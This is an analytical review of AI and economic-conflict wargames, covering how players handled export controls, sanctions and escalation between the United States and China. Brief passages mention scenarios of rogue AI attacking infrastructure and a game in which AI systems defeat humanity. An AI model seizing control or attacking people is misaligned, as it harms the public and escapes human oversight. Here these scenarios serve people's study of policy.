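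This is roughly how the leading state behaves in the worked example. There, the leader valued staying ahead at 100, and controls that left the target a 0.2 chance of catching up gave the leader no reason to strike. If the leader instead believes in a lasting first-mover advantage and values staying ahead at 300, with the other numbers unchanged, relying on the controls is worth 0.8 × 300 = 240 and a strike is worth 0.95 × 300 − 20 = 265. The leader now prefers to strike, even with the same controls in place.

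The players' recommendations also differed according to how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Most economic moves are slow. A ban on chipmaking equipment would do almost nothing within 12 months, though a ban on finished chips might hamper a $200 billion programme that presumably still has to buy many of them. Somebody who thinks the programme will take five years can wait for either ban to work. A player who believes both that the first country to reach AGI wins everything and that AGI is close therefore has two separate reasons to prefer something faster than export controls.

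The players' most concrete ideas concerned the United States itself. They often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation for AI companies, and they identified ways to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures are not coercion or denial, but speeding up the United States reduces China's chance of catching up, just as slowing China down does. By the logic of the worked example, a crash programme at home could therefore also make waiting look worse to Beijing. China would still be free to respond in kind by spending more, which a chip embargo is meant to prevent.

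RAND's summary of the exercise is much vaguer about moves against China. It refers to "actions to counter China's AI progress" without listing them, which could mean tighter chip controls, sanctions on Chinese laboratories or sabotage of their data centres. The summary therefore doesn't show whether players chose economic measures before disruptive ones, alongside them or instead of them, or who backed which. It does show that players recognised a conflict between helping American AI and keeping a crisis stable, but a chip ban and a cyberattack could both create that conflict.

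The scenario also doesn't include a Chinese response. After the players decide what to do about Beijing's programme, the next news they receive is about an American company. If the company is right, the exercise ends with China facing a rival that has AGI, restricts China's access to chips, and can't credibly promise to use its lead gently. Fearon's commitment problem is most severe at this point, and a China player's response would be most useful here.

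### Cyber Surprise and the other scenarios

RAND also ran a scenario called Cyber Surprise six times. China has a plan in Two Moonshots, but in Cyber Surprise it has a lead, and the players favoured an aggressive response.

The result suggests that American players become less patient when China is ahead, but it is poor evidence about whether they would try economic pressure first. Chip controls do little about a lead that already exists, since China would keep both its model and the chips it runs on, though an aggressive response could still be economic, such as freezing the American assets of every large Chinese AI company at once.

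Economic moves barely appear in the other scenarios. The closest example is in Viral Uplift, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants, over ten runs, debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. Restricting models could mean denying foreign users access, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, but it could equally mean imposing safety rules on American companies.

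In Robot Insurgency, a scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China had done it, the attack would be an act of war, and the response should aim to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they said, they would need China's help within days. They thought they could not prepare for both possibilities.

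The report mentions neither export controls nor sanctions, although RAND had invited people from the Commerce and Treasury departments, which run them. A reversible economic move ought to appeal when blame is uncertain, because the government could suspend chip sales while it investigated and resume them if a machine turned out to be responsible. The players instead looked for steps they would not regret whoever was to blame, such as hardening networks and isolating suspect data centres. They did ask for "flexible deterrence options" to discourage other states from exploiting the crisis. In American military planning, a similar phrase covers economic steps, including freezing assets, as well as troop movements, so some players may have had sanctions in mind.

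The players had reason to be cautious, apart from any quirks in the notetaking. A sanction can be legally reversed, but a Chinese government that has just been falsely accused of attacking Los Angeles may be unwilling to share data about its networks. The players also wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI to be set up in advance, and a mistaken sanction in the first week could make it harder to use.

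### An exercise with Chinese players but no record of moves

Some exercises about a Chinese AGI do not script China's actions. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, ran one such crisis simulation on 8 April 2025 at a symposium of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and then the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

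Some participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China, so a person could have decided how China responded to an American move. The institute's account describes the questions the teams argued about, such as how to verify intelligence, what response would be proportional and how to contain the danger. It doesn't report what any team did or how the crisis ended, and it mentions no export controls or sanctions. One attendee, Peter Huang, said the government had no plan or manual for any of these contingencies, which fits RAND's finding that players kept asking for playbooks.

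The facts were also harder to establish in the institute's exercise than in Two Moonshots. Players had to work out whether a laboratory had lost control of its system, whether a foreign power was involved and whether China had AGI at all. Until they knew what China had done, they would have struggled to tell Beijing what it had to stop doing to get its chips back.

### The Situation Room exercise of 2022

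The most senior and most secret exercise of this kind was a planning process that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, started in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that the meetings took place in the White House Situation Room, with representatives from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

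The participants were serving officials, a large advantage over a panel made up mostly of analysts. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, and Sullivan told TIME that this included "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. So China's moves were not fully scripted, although American officials worked them out. The details remain classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

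The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (January 2026) gives more detail about the exercise, which it describes as covering everything from trade wars to real wars. Asked whether the officials had ever considered a scenario in which the private sector's interests won out over the government's, Sullivan replied that they had not considered a rollback of American export controls. Their scenarios presumed that the controls would continue. He called this perhaps a "failure of imagination on my part", and explained that because the first Trump administration had pursued a policy consistent with Biden's, he had not expected the second to reverse it. The looser rule on Nvidia's H200 came the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as one of two developments that sent mixed signals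 about American aims.

Sullivan regrets the omission because he thinks the rollback is a gift to China, whose main constraint in AI is chips. The omission also matters for the study of escalation, because if controls never end, officials thinking through China's moves have no prospect of relief to weigh. In the worked example, a target under tight controls used force when it expected them to last and waited when it saw an even chance that they would end soon. An exercise that treats the controls as permanent examines only the first case. If the officials found China belligerent, that assumption may have been part of the reason.

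It also leaves out a fairly ordinary way for a crisis to calm down. A Chinese official who expects American chip companies to lobby their way back into the market has a reason to wait. Nvidia's chief executive did spend much of 2025 winning over President Trump. This doesn't make the rollback wise, because more chips improve China's chance of catching up, which tempts the leader to strike in the worked example. But officials who want to know how China would respond to export controls need an exercise in which the China side judges for itself how long the controls will last.

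RAND's exercises have a milder version of the same problem, because players assume present conditions continue unless the scenario changes them. Players can recommend loosening the export controls, but the script includes no way for Beijing to reward them for it.

### What a script can and cannot test

With a scripted China, every group that plays a scenario faces much the same opponent, so differences between the groups come mainly from the players. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its courses of action between runs, which weakens this advantage a little. In Two Moonshots, beliefs about first-mover advantage were associated with aggressive recommendations, a pattern that would be harder to see if six Chinese teams had each created a different crisis. A scripted exercise can also fit into two hours, and senior officials are more likely to take part for two hours than for two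 days.

The weak point on the American side is that players choose among courses of action somebody else has drafted. Export controls will look moderate if the draft lists them next to "sabotage the Chinese programme" and hostile if it lists them next to "open talks". Players can suggest their own ideas, but with about an hour for each turn, most of the discussion is likely to stay close to the drafted options. Players are also only advising a president, so nobody has to deal with legal objections from Nvidia or explain to the Dutch government why its engineers must leave China at short notice.

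Even with no one playing China, a scripted exercise could test half of the question about substitutes, namely whether the side imposing economic measures substitutes them for disruptive ones. RAND could run Two Moonshots twelve times and remove every new economic measure from the staff's options in six of the runs. If the groups without economic options recommended sabotage more often, that would suggest that American players use economic moves in place of disruptive ones.

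Each side of the comparison would need more than six groups, though. Suppose five of the six groups without economic options recommended sabotage, compared with two of the six groups with them. If the options made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 12 percent of the time. With twelve groups on each side and the same proportions, ten against four, the figure falls to about 2 percent. An organisation that has run hundreds of these sessions could plausibly run 24 more.

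Exercises with a scripted China cannot show how China would respond to economic pressure, however many times RAND repeats them. Letting the facilitator choose among several prewritten Chinese replies to match the players' recommendation would not fix this. A chip embargo could then lead to a cut in rare earths, and an offer of talks to a summit, but each reply would still be the designers' opinion. Players who met a Chinese blockade after their embargo would nevertheless remember it as something that happened. Learning how a person in Beijing's position responds to a chip cutoff requires someone to play that role, as people do in RAND's Breakwater game.

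## Games in which people play China

People play China in several AI exercises, including RAND's Breakwater. An older example is *Intelligence Rising*, the AI race game introduced earlier. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create it, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the designers wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions about how advanced AI might develop. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, runs another series. In both *Intelligence Rising* and that series, a person decides how China responds to an American move, but a facilitator decides how much either move achieves.

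### How Intelligence Rising works

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A team usually has two or three people. Each turn covers about two years, in which a team chooses AI research to pursue and takes two "policy actions" that the players describe in their own words. Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and can keep a move secret from everyone but the facilitator. The facilitator then works out the results using dice and each team's scores for money and for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

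Some of these rules suit economic moves. Two years is long enough for a ban on chipmaking equipment to hurt, and players write their own actions instead of choosing from a menu. But an export control uses up half of a government's policy actions for the turn, so it has to look as useful as a treaty or a cyber operation. It also has to be public so that companies can comply, and a player who fears retaliation may prefer a secret cyberattack.

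The facilitators noticed that many players thought cyber operations broke fewer norms than military force, and cyber espionage was common from early in the games. Players may often have used cyber operations where they would otherwise have used sanctions as a mild alternative to force.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the rules originally combined compute with researchers and data in a single score for a team's "AI R&D capacity". Under that score, losing chips had much the same effect as losing scientists to a rival. The designers added a mechanism for compute after a participant asked for one.

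The evidence comes from three facilitators' recollections of 43 of these games. They filled in a form after 17 of the games, recording the main events and rating how prominent each of eleven themes had been, such as military threats and competition for researchers. They also wrote reports for clients on about a quarter of the games. In 2024 each facilitator reread their own forms and listed the patterns they recalled, and a fourth colleague led a session in which they grouped the answers. Facilitators thinking back two or three years will probably remember an invasion of Taiwan better than a change in licensing policy.

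### Chips and Taiwan

The facilitators' main finding about supply is that disruptions to compute tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and made the world of the game less stable and the players less trusting. Their example goes as follows:

1. The China team blockades Taiwan's chip exports.
2. American companies lose AI R&D capacity, and their research slows.
3. The United States responds, in a way that Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't specify.
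4. Global stability, which the game scores out of ten, falls because of the response, but the escalation remains contained.

China starts this sequence by using force, so the example can't show an export control leading to force. China uses ships to gain the kind of control over chip supplies that the United States has sought through licences. The example does suggest that players can suffer a severe loss of chips without starting a wider war over it, though it would be more informative if we knew why the escalation stopped. The American team may have decided that Taiwan's chips weren't worth a war, or the facilitator may have ruled that its response had only limited effects.

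Gruetzemacher and colleagues group all supply disruptions under player actions that affect another team's R&D capacity. That category would include an American export control, a Chinese blockade and an attack on a chip factory. Because the facilitators don't isolate export controls, readers can't tell from the findings whether a licensing rule caused as much mistrust as a blockade. The stability score doesn't help much either. In one typical case it fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unsolved problems with AI or hostile acts between the two countries, and chips are only one possible source of those.

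Compute mattered more directly in the later games. In about a third of "the most recent" ones (the facilitators don't say how many games they count as recent), compute was China's main motive for moving on Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took over TSMC's factories. American and other Western companies then fell well behind because they could get chips only from factories elsewhere.

These invasions may be evidence that chip controls are a step toward force. The United States imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, and the later games probably took place after that, when the people playing China would have known they couldn't just buy the best chips. But TSMC would be a tempting target even without export controls, since taking it hurts the American companies whatever China does with the factories. To separate the two motives, the facilitators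 would need to compare games in which China could buy chips freely with games in which it couldn't.

The facilitator's rulings can also affect a player's decision to invade. In some games, China restarted production at the captured factories and increased its own compute. If the China player expects the facilitator to overlook how much a captured factory depends on foreign suppliers, that player has a stronger reason to invade than China's real leaders do.

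The facilitators also warn against overemphasizing Taiwan. Military force usually played no major role until near the end of a game. When players used it earlier, it was mostly over Taiwan or in a naval blockade of China, and it was important but not decisive.

### Attacks by the side that is losing

Force became much more common near the end of the games. In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI, which the facilitators compare in importance to farming or the steam engine. Either country could be the attacker. Many of the attacks were cyber operations, but some games ended in conventional war, and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. The facilitators say the experience made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

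Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to causes of the attacks other than chip controls, though the controls may sometimes have helped put the losing side behind. When both governments intervened little, American and other Western companies tended to pull ahead, neglected safety, and sometimes provoked a violent Chinese response. China was more likely to attack if two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, so part of the motive was fear of an AI that nobody could control.

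The other fear was of what the winner would do, which is the shifting-power problem that theorists describe. The facilitators came to think the best remedy was an advance agreement that whoever won would leave the other side's government and values alone. An American offer to resume chip sales wouldn't have addressed either fear. It might have helped earlier, when China could still have used the chips to catch up.

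The length of a turn also helps explain why the attacks came so late. A chip embargo on the last turn does almost nothing, because the game ends before the target runs short. A losing team with two actions left would be foolish to use one on sanctions. So choosing force at that point doesn't show that the players thought economic pressure had failed, and they may never have tried it.

### One game from the China player's side

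In one online game, the China player went from diplomacy to force with no economic move in between. Two people played the United States, and China, Tencent and Alphabet had one player each.

China began by pressing the United States and Alphabet to share their AI technology, warning that it would otherwise concentrate on building its own capabilities. It did not threaten to restrict trade. The Americans spent several turns negotiating an agreement under which each government would restrain its own companies and everyone would share safety research. Chinese posturing off Taiwan led to a clash in which both navies lost a ship, but the fighting died down quickly because the agreement depended on peace.

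Meanwhile, China was quietly building up its cyber power. When it seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the Americans let Alphabet research cyber weapons in breach of the agreement. Alphabet went further and openly pursued AGI. That turn, China responded by attacking Alphabet's headquarters with military force and launching a cyberattack on its servers. The American president retaliated with nuclear weapons against Chinese technology companies, but China still won the game.

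The facilitator and three of the players wrote accounts of the game from memory, and none of them mentioned anyone imposing or proposing an export control, a sanction or a cut in trade. By the end, China had little reason to try any of these, because Alphabet seemed to be one step from AGI and already had what it needed to take that step.

The facilitator influenced the player's decision to have China attack. The player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned, in a private call, that other countries would condone military force. A written summary of the game that said only "China attacked" would leave out the facilitator's role.

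The facilitator also left out most of the economic damage. The China player said afterwards that the collapse of the American state and its trade with China should have caused a worldwide recession, but nobody mentioned this during the game. If going to war doesn't hurt a country's economy, players lose one of the main reasons to stop at economic pressure.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

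The AI Futures Project's exercises start much closer to the end of the race. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes one with about a dozen people. Two of them played the American president and his chief of staff, and a third played the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine what it valued. Each round took half an hour and represented a few months.

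In that exercise, AI abilities advanced at the pace of "AI 2027", the project's best-known forecast. If the facilitator keeps to such a schedule whatever the players do, chip controls can change who has the most powerful AI but can't delay its arrival, so players who understand this have little reason to propose them.

The project also runs variants with different assumptions about the governments. In "Plan A", the American government is competent and very worried about AI, and leads an international agreement to pause development. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government has those qualities instead, and regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. Everyone else behaves roughly as the players expect them to in real life. One person played a game of each kind. The humans easily won the Plan A game because they got their pause, while the AIs easily won the Optimal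 China game.

That player attributed the difference to leverage. The United States had more compute and more influence over other countries. In Plan A, the United States could keep racing without a deal and would probably win, so China was happy with almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, not even economic partners such as Brazil would support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, even if China led in safety research and put everything it had into closing the compute gap, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care about the danger.

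China could have threatened to withhold its rare-earth magnets, though, since foreign carmakers depend on them. The player's recollections of Optimal China include missile strikes on data centres but no export control, sanction or rare-earth cut by either side, so we don't know whether anyone considered one. Another person familiar with the game thought China had been too timid and should have pushed harder for an early deal.

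Cutting off rare earths would probably not have been enough. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, and the leading American laboratory already controlled around a fifth of the world's AI systems. Its data centres would have kept running without new magnets. Angry carmakers might have pushed Washington toward talks, but a government that expected to win outright within the year could have withstood considerable pressure from them. If the same game started three years earlier, a shortage of magnets could slow the construction of data centres.

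The missile strikes destroyed much of the world's compute, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 3 a month. A country that loses access to Taiwan's output misses additions equal to 3 percent of the stock each month, which hardly matters in a short crisis. If missiles destroy 70 units, those 3 units equal 10 percent of what remains. An attack on existing chips therefore makes chip controls work faster and gives both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

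### "AI 2027" as a story

"AI 2027" itself, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a written scenario with two endings. Some well-informed forecasters decided what both governments would do, so it is evidence of what they found plausible, not of how anyone playing China behaved. It covers chip controls in more detail than the exercises do.

In the story, American export controls help hold China to about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. China smuggles in some chips and makes others that are about three years behind the best. It then pools its companies' research and much of its compute in one enormous, well-guarded site. In early 2027 it steals the leading American company's model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces toward Taiwan.

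That summer the White House tightens the chip restrictions again and draws up plans to bomb Chinese data centres if China looks likely to overtake the United States despite them. Chinese leaders discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the American advantage in chips, but hold back because the United States would keep its large existing stock. The General Secretary instead has his diplomats prepare for an arms control treaty, with a threat to Taiwan in reserve.

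*AI 2027* gives a coherent account of how economic denial could lead through theft and sabotage to the edge of war, and of why it might stop there. China gives a good reason for waiting, but the scenario could just as easily have had the General Secretary invade. Even people who like the scenario disagree about how realistic its main branches are. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, praises the scenario but calls the "Race" ending the only realistic path. It finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the "Slowdown" ending, which wasn't meant to be realistic.

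The story can also shape what players do. In Contrary Research's strategy game inspired by it, teams submit their decisions privately and an AI game master narrates the results. In the game's timeline, China steals model weights in early 2027 and the United States authorises cyber operations in return. A player who has just read that will find it natural to answer the next provocation with another cyber operation. If the timeline had begun with a magnet shortage and a suspended chip licence, the players might have thought of trade first.

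### Who plays, and what the rules reward

Most of the evidence comes from people who were already worried about AI. At least 39 of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to, and they were the majority in 25 of those games. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. All five conference games were held at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is widespread. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but the games are weaker evidence for this because so many players were already alarmed.

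Few of the people who played China can have known much about its government. Twenty-one of the games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore, and eight were fully remote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that many players, who were mostly American or European, were more comfortable in Western roles, although they add that a confident portrayal isn't necessarily accurate.

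The facilitators describe the China of their games as fairly rational, consistent and at least as careful about safety as the United States. This may be a good guess about the real China, or it may result from having people who care about AI safety play a government that faces no elections. In the online game, by contrast, the China player expected the others to be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safe, and chose China partly to teach them to be careful about cooperating with ruthless actors. Neither portrayal is strong evidence of how officials in Beijing would respond to a ban on servicing chipmaking machines.

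In the online game, a team won if it stayed three points ahead of all the others for one round in military, diplomatic or cyber power or in money. One of the American players complained that one side could win or everybody could lose, but they could not all win together. Under such rules, an economic move that makes both countries a little poorer and keeps the peace gains a team nothing unless it helps that team pull ahead.

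This could hide any effect of chip controls. In the worked example, a target that valued success highly enough used force whether or not the controls were in place. If a game's rules make every player value success that highly, the losing side will attack with or without export controls, and comparing the games will make the controls look harmless. The AI Futures Project's exercises start late, which has a similar effect because the prize is already close and there is little time to try anything slow. Real governments also have to think about next year's exports and jobs, which are much more prominent in games of trade and financial conflict.

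## Exercises on economic conflict over Taiwan

The MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* gives the most detailed public account of a game about economic conflict over Taiwan. Thirty experts represented nearly a dozen countries in the game, which MIT held over two days in June 2023. The game did not involve AI. The teams used tariffs, sanctions and export controls to fight over Taiwan's trade, and people playing China chose how Beijing would respond.

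### Three years of sanctions at MIT

In *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China*, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2023) describe an exercise they helped to organise. The players included economists, former economic officials, business leaders and specialists on the region. The scenario is set in 2025, after Taiwan has elected a president who advocates a "separate identity". Beijing has begun military exercises near the island's ports and imposed customs rules that disrupt its trade. The American president wants to respond economically and avoid military conflict. Each team makes three moves, each representing a year, and a control team adjudicates.

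The designers ordered the American team to avoid war, so its first moves don't show that it chose sanctions over force. But if a team under such orders drifts towards military measures anyway, we learn more than we would from the same drift in a game that allowed war from the start.

In the first year, the United States revised its tariffs to punish China's high-tech sectors and expanded its financial sanctions. China retaliated by restricting exports of industrial inputs and some commodities to the United States and its allies. The restrictions included chemicals that drug makers need, which surprised the American team. China also sold American financial assets. America's allies refused to recognise the Chinese customs rules but did not join the sanctions.

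The measures spread from industry to industry in the second year. The United States froze some Chinese bank assets, put export controls on high-tech components and services, and organised its allies to halt direct investment in China. China spent more at home to support its economy and worked with India, Russia and others to get around the sanctions. It also offered Europe better trade terms while hinting that it might support Russia's war in Ukraine, and Europe responded by giving Taiwan more support. Japan banned exports of high-tech equipment to China and sent its coast guard to escort Japanese ships to Taiwan.

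In the third year, China offered a way out, under which Taiwan would give up some symbolic sovereignty by submitting detailed customs data to Beijing. The Chinese team was considering export restrictions that would have badly hurt its rivals but risked shutting down much more of China's own economy. One participant called them a "murder-suicide package". The United States and its allies backed military escorts for ships going to Taiwan if the Chinese sanctions and customs rules continued. The game ended before it was clear whether Taipei would give in or the conflict would become more military.

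The escort plan is evidence that economic pressure can be a step towards force, though here the pressure was China's. The coalition tied the escorts to the Chinese measures and backed the plan even though the American president had wanted to avoid a military conflict. Even if escorts never fire, they put warships where a clash could start. In *Lights Out?*, a study of separate games about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Cancian and Heginbotham warn that any blockade creates pressures that could lead to a large-scale war.

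The American sanctions had no such visible effect on China. After two years of sanctions, the Chinese team was weighing an offer against a trade embargo. Gilboy and Heginbotham don't report that it planned an attack, though it might have done so in a fourth turn.

### What the conflict cost

In MIT's economic model, the world economy at the end of the third year was about 4 percent smaller than projected for 2027, a loss of $4.3 trillion in 2015 dollars. China's economy was 11 percent ($2.2 trillion) smaller than it would have been without the crisis, and the American economy was 4 percent ($905 billion) smaller. Taiwan's economy lost 7 percent in the first year, 14 percent in the second and 11 percent in the third, or 32 percent in all.

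Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about 9.6 percent of its GDP in the first year. An economic conflict on the MIT scale would therefore be well worth its cost if it prevented the war, but if the war came anyway, the world would bear the losses from both.

The gap between Chinese and American losses grew in the second year. By then the Chinese team was struggling to find ways to hurt the United States that wouldn't hurt China at least as much, while the American team kept finding new measures against China and enlisting allies to amplify them. Gilboy and Heginbotham think the prospect of losing more may help to deter Beijing. That seems plausible before a conflict starts, but once it has started, a government that can no longer retaliate economically without much harm to itself has to concede, damage its own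 economy or use force. By the end of the game, economic losses had also caused social and political instability in all the main countries, which might make a leader more willing to settle or more afraid of looking weak.

### Why the teams misread each other

China's sale of American assets may have been defensive. A government that expects Washington to freeze its assets has good reason to sell them first, especially after Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. But the sale added to the other players' sense that China was on the offensive. A year later, the United States froze Chinese bank assets. The Chinese team may have judged the danger correctly, or its sale may have helped cause the freeze.

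Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Economic moves are especially prone to it because the same transaction often protects one side and hurts the other. Selling bonds moves the seller's money out of reach and lowers the price of everyone else's bonds. Stockpiling looks like preparation for a fight even though it takes nothing from anyone.

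The teams also gave too little weight to offers and too much to threats. China's approach to Europe failed because it combined the two, and the Europeans cared far more about possible Chinese support for Russia than about better trade terms. The American team did better by offering its allies more trade and investment while it built support for sanctions on China. Gilboy and Heginbotham rate this among the most effective American moves.

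The long turns may have made offers easier to miss. A team that learns of a year of its rival's actions all at once can easily overlook one conciliatory gesture among a dozen hostile measures. A real diplomat would hear of the gesture around the time it was made and could ask what it meant.

Earlier exercises also suggest that offers deserve more attention. CNAS's *Containing Crisis* (2021) used scenario exercises to examine whether economic coercion could calm a crisis. It concluded that persuasion might improve America's negotiating position more than coercion would, and proposed keeping any economic escalation within set limits.

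### Heavy sanctions at once, or a little at a time

Gilboy and Heginbotham draw nearly the opposite lesson from their own game. They argue that gradual pressure undermines deterrence and that sanctions would probably have the greatest effect if the United States imposed heavy ones early and all at once. They want Washington to prepare a "single integrated operational plan" for economic conflict, named after the American plan for nuclear war, and to warn China in advance of what it could face.

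Their game can't confirm this advice, because nobody played a version in which the United States opened with its heaviest sanctions. In the game, sanctions were gradual and escalation was rapid, but a harsher opening might have led to escalation sooner. Even the fairly limited American measures of the first year led the Chinese team to cut supplies, which the American team hadn't expected. A Chinese team facing much heavier losses might have used its "murder-suicide package" two years earlier. Players who mistook a defensive asset sale for an attack would very likely have seen a huge sanctions package as an attack too.

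The United States would also have acted without its allies, who stayed out of the sanctions in the first year. In the RAND podcast interview *Deterring China from Attacking Taiwan* (2026), Howard Shatz describes modelling by RAND economists in which sanctions by the United States and Taiwan alone would lower China's GDP by about 1 percent a year and America's by about 0.5 percent. If Japan, Australia, Britain and the European Union joined in very deep sanctions, China would lose about 2.6 percent a year, and the United States would lose less than it would without them because the sanctioning countries would trade more with each other. China's percentage loss would then be more than five times America's, rather than twice.

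Still, the game gives some support for imposing sanctions quickly. China used the second year to boost its economy and route trade around the sanctions. CSIS's *Sunk Costs* argues that gradual sanctions tend to fail because they give the target time to adapt in this way, and because the target may mistake early restraint for a lack of resolve. Sanctions that came sooner and hit harder than Beijing expected might make it revise its estimate of what an attack would cost. Trachtenberg (2023) also favours imposing penalties before China attacks rather than afterwards.

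Other games show how hard it is to time sanctions. In the games behind CNAS's *No Winners in This Game* (2023), limited sanctions seemed unlikely to change Chinese policy, but the United States and its partners hesitated to impose severe ones for fear of harming their own economies. CNAS expects governments to hold back the harshest measures until a war has begun, although sanctions take months or years to work. CNAS's *The Poison Frog Strategy* describes a game in which China seized Taiwanese islands. Sanctions took too long to work and looked too weak to make China return them.

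Much of this dispute comes from treating threatened and imposed sanctions as the same thing. Suppose China values leaving Taiwan alone at 30 and attacking it at 35, and heavy sanctions would reduce the value of either option by 20. Without sanctions, China attacks. If Washington credibly threatens to impose them only after an attack, attacking is worth 15 and leaving Taiwan alone is still worth 30, so China holds off. But if Washington imposes them in advance with no intention of lifting them, attacking is worth 15 and leaving Taiwan alone is worth 10, so China attacks.

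Early sanctions can still deter if Beijing expects them to end once it backs down. With these numbers, China holds off if it puts the chance of relief above 25 percent. A threat also works if China puts the chance that Washington will carry it out above 25 percent. Imposing sanctions early removes doubt about whether the United States would impose them, but China must then believe that the United States would lift them. Gilboy and Heginbotham's proposal to warn China in advance relies on the threat, while their proposal to apply heavy sanctions early also needs a believable promise of relief.

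Their nuclear analogy also suggests a problem with building a sanctions plan around a single heavy package. The first nuclear plan, drawn up in 1960, left the president little choice but an enormous attack, and officials spent years adding smaller options. A single sanctions package would likewise leave little to threaten next. The plan would also need a way to divide up sanctions relief, so that China could earn part of it by giving up part of what it was doing.

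CSIS doubts that Western leaders would impose severe sanctions early enough. Voters and companies would resist, and some allies would accuse the United States of causing the crisis. Even a correct forecast of the damage from sanctions may not stop an attack. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin's economic officials reportedly gave him forecasts of economic damage worse than what followed. CSIS concludes that sanctions would do little to deter China without a credible military threat, and that early sanctions might work best if Xi Jinping saw them as the first step towards the United States using force.

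Bromley and Freymann (2024), in *On Day One*, reject the choice between gradual and early sanctions. They think China would probably be resilient to a hard break, and that trying to force one would not serve American interests. They propose that Washington publish in advance a plan for "avalanche decoupling", which would not try to cut China off all at once. It would begin on the first day of a Taiwan crisis as part of a wider economic recovery programme.

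### Two exercises in Taipei

*Targeting Taiwan* (2024) describes an exercise held in Taipei in August 2024 by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, and the Taiwan Academy of Banking and Finance. Twenty people, most of them senior Taiwanese banking and finance experts, played policymakers in Taiwan, the United States and China. The designers assumed that China would try to win without a war, so they treated economic coercion as a substitute for invasion from the start.

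The first scenario covered several years. The China team banned Taiwanese farm products and chemicals, blocked payments and spread rumours meant to start bank runs. The American team responded by inspecting more Chinese goods for forced labour. The China team considered the inspections largely counterproductive, because enforcement could take months or years and most of the burden would fall on multinational companies. The team thought a visit to Taiwan by senior American officials and chief executives would have done more to undermine its campaign.

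The China team was also surprised that Taiwan made so little use of its chips. It said Taiwan could have given China pause just by announcing plans to slow or halt semiconductor exports and sending Beijing private messages. This is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave, since most of the players were Taiwanese bankers. It also concerns threats used for bargaining, so it doesn't support an indefinite ban.

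The second scenario took place over weeks and months. The China team hacked banks, cut undersea cables and attacked the power grid, and the American team signalled that it might respond with sanctions or even military action. The shorter timeframe seems to have made trade measures less attractive to both sides, though the designers had built this scenario around cyberattacks.

In two further scenarios, the designers wrote China's moves themselves, including a 90-day military exercise that effectively blockaded Taiwan's main ports. The American team found it easier to respond to open military pressure than to quiet economic pressure. It proposed naval escorts, rapid decoupling and an end to China's normal trading status. It also said its earlier responses had needed military pressure behind them to establish clear red lines. The China team, however, thought Taiwan's financial resilience would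 complicate China's decisions but American conventional forces would not.

FDD recommends imposing significant costs at the start, so that China can't adapt to slowly rising sanctions as Russia did. The exercise did not compare this approach with gradual sanctions. FDD (2025) describes a follow-up exercise on Chinese pressure against Taiwan's energy supplies. That exercise does not show what makes such a crisis worse, because the designers set its second scenario as a direct escalation from the first.

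The other Taipei exercise was held on 15 and 16 April 2026 and set in 2030. National Chengchi University's *2026 TTX 政經軍心情勢推演圓滿落幕* (2026) reports that officials, academics and people from industry worked through seven "moves", beginning with Chinese military pressure. Domino Theory, a news site, lists export controls as part of the sixth and AI as part of the seventh. The moves were more topics for discussion than choices by opposing teams. The university doesn't say that anyone played Beijing, and it had not yet published the full record and recommendations when it described the event.

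In the session on chips and AI, the United States was demanding that TSMC move much of its advanced production out of Taiwan. The participants concluded that TSMC's commercial interests might diverge from Taiwan's strategic interests as the company became more international. A game in which one player represents both Taiwan and TSMC would miss this conflict.

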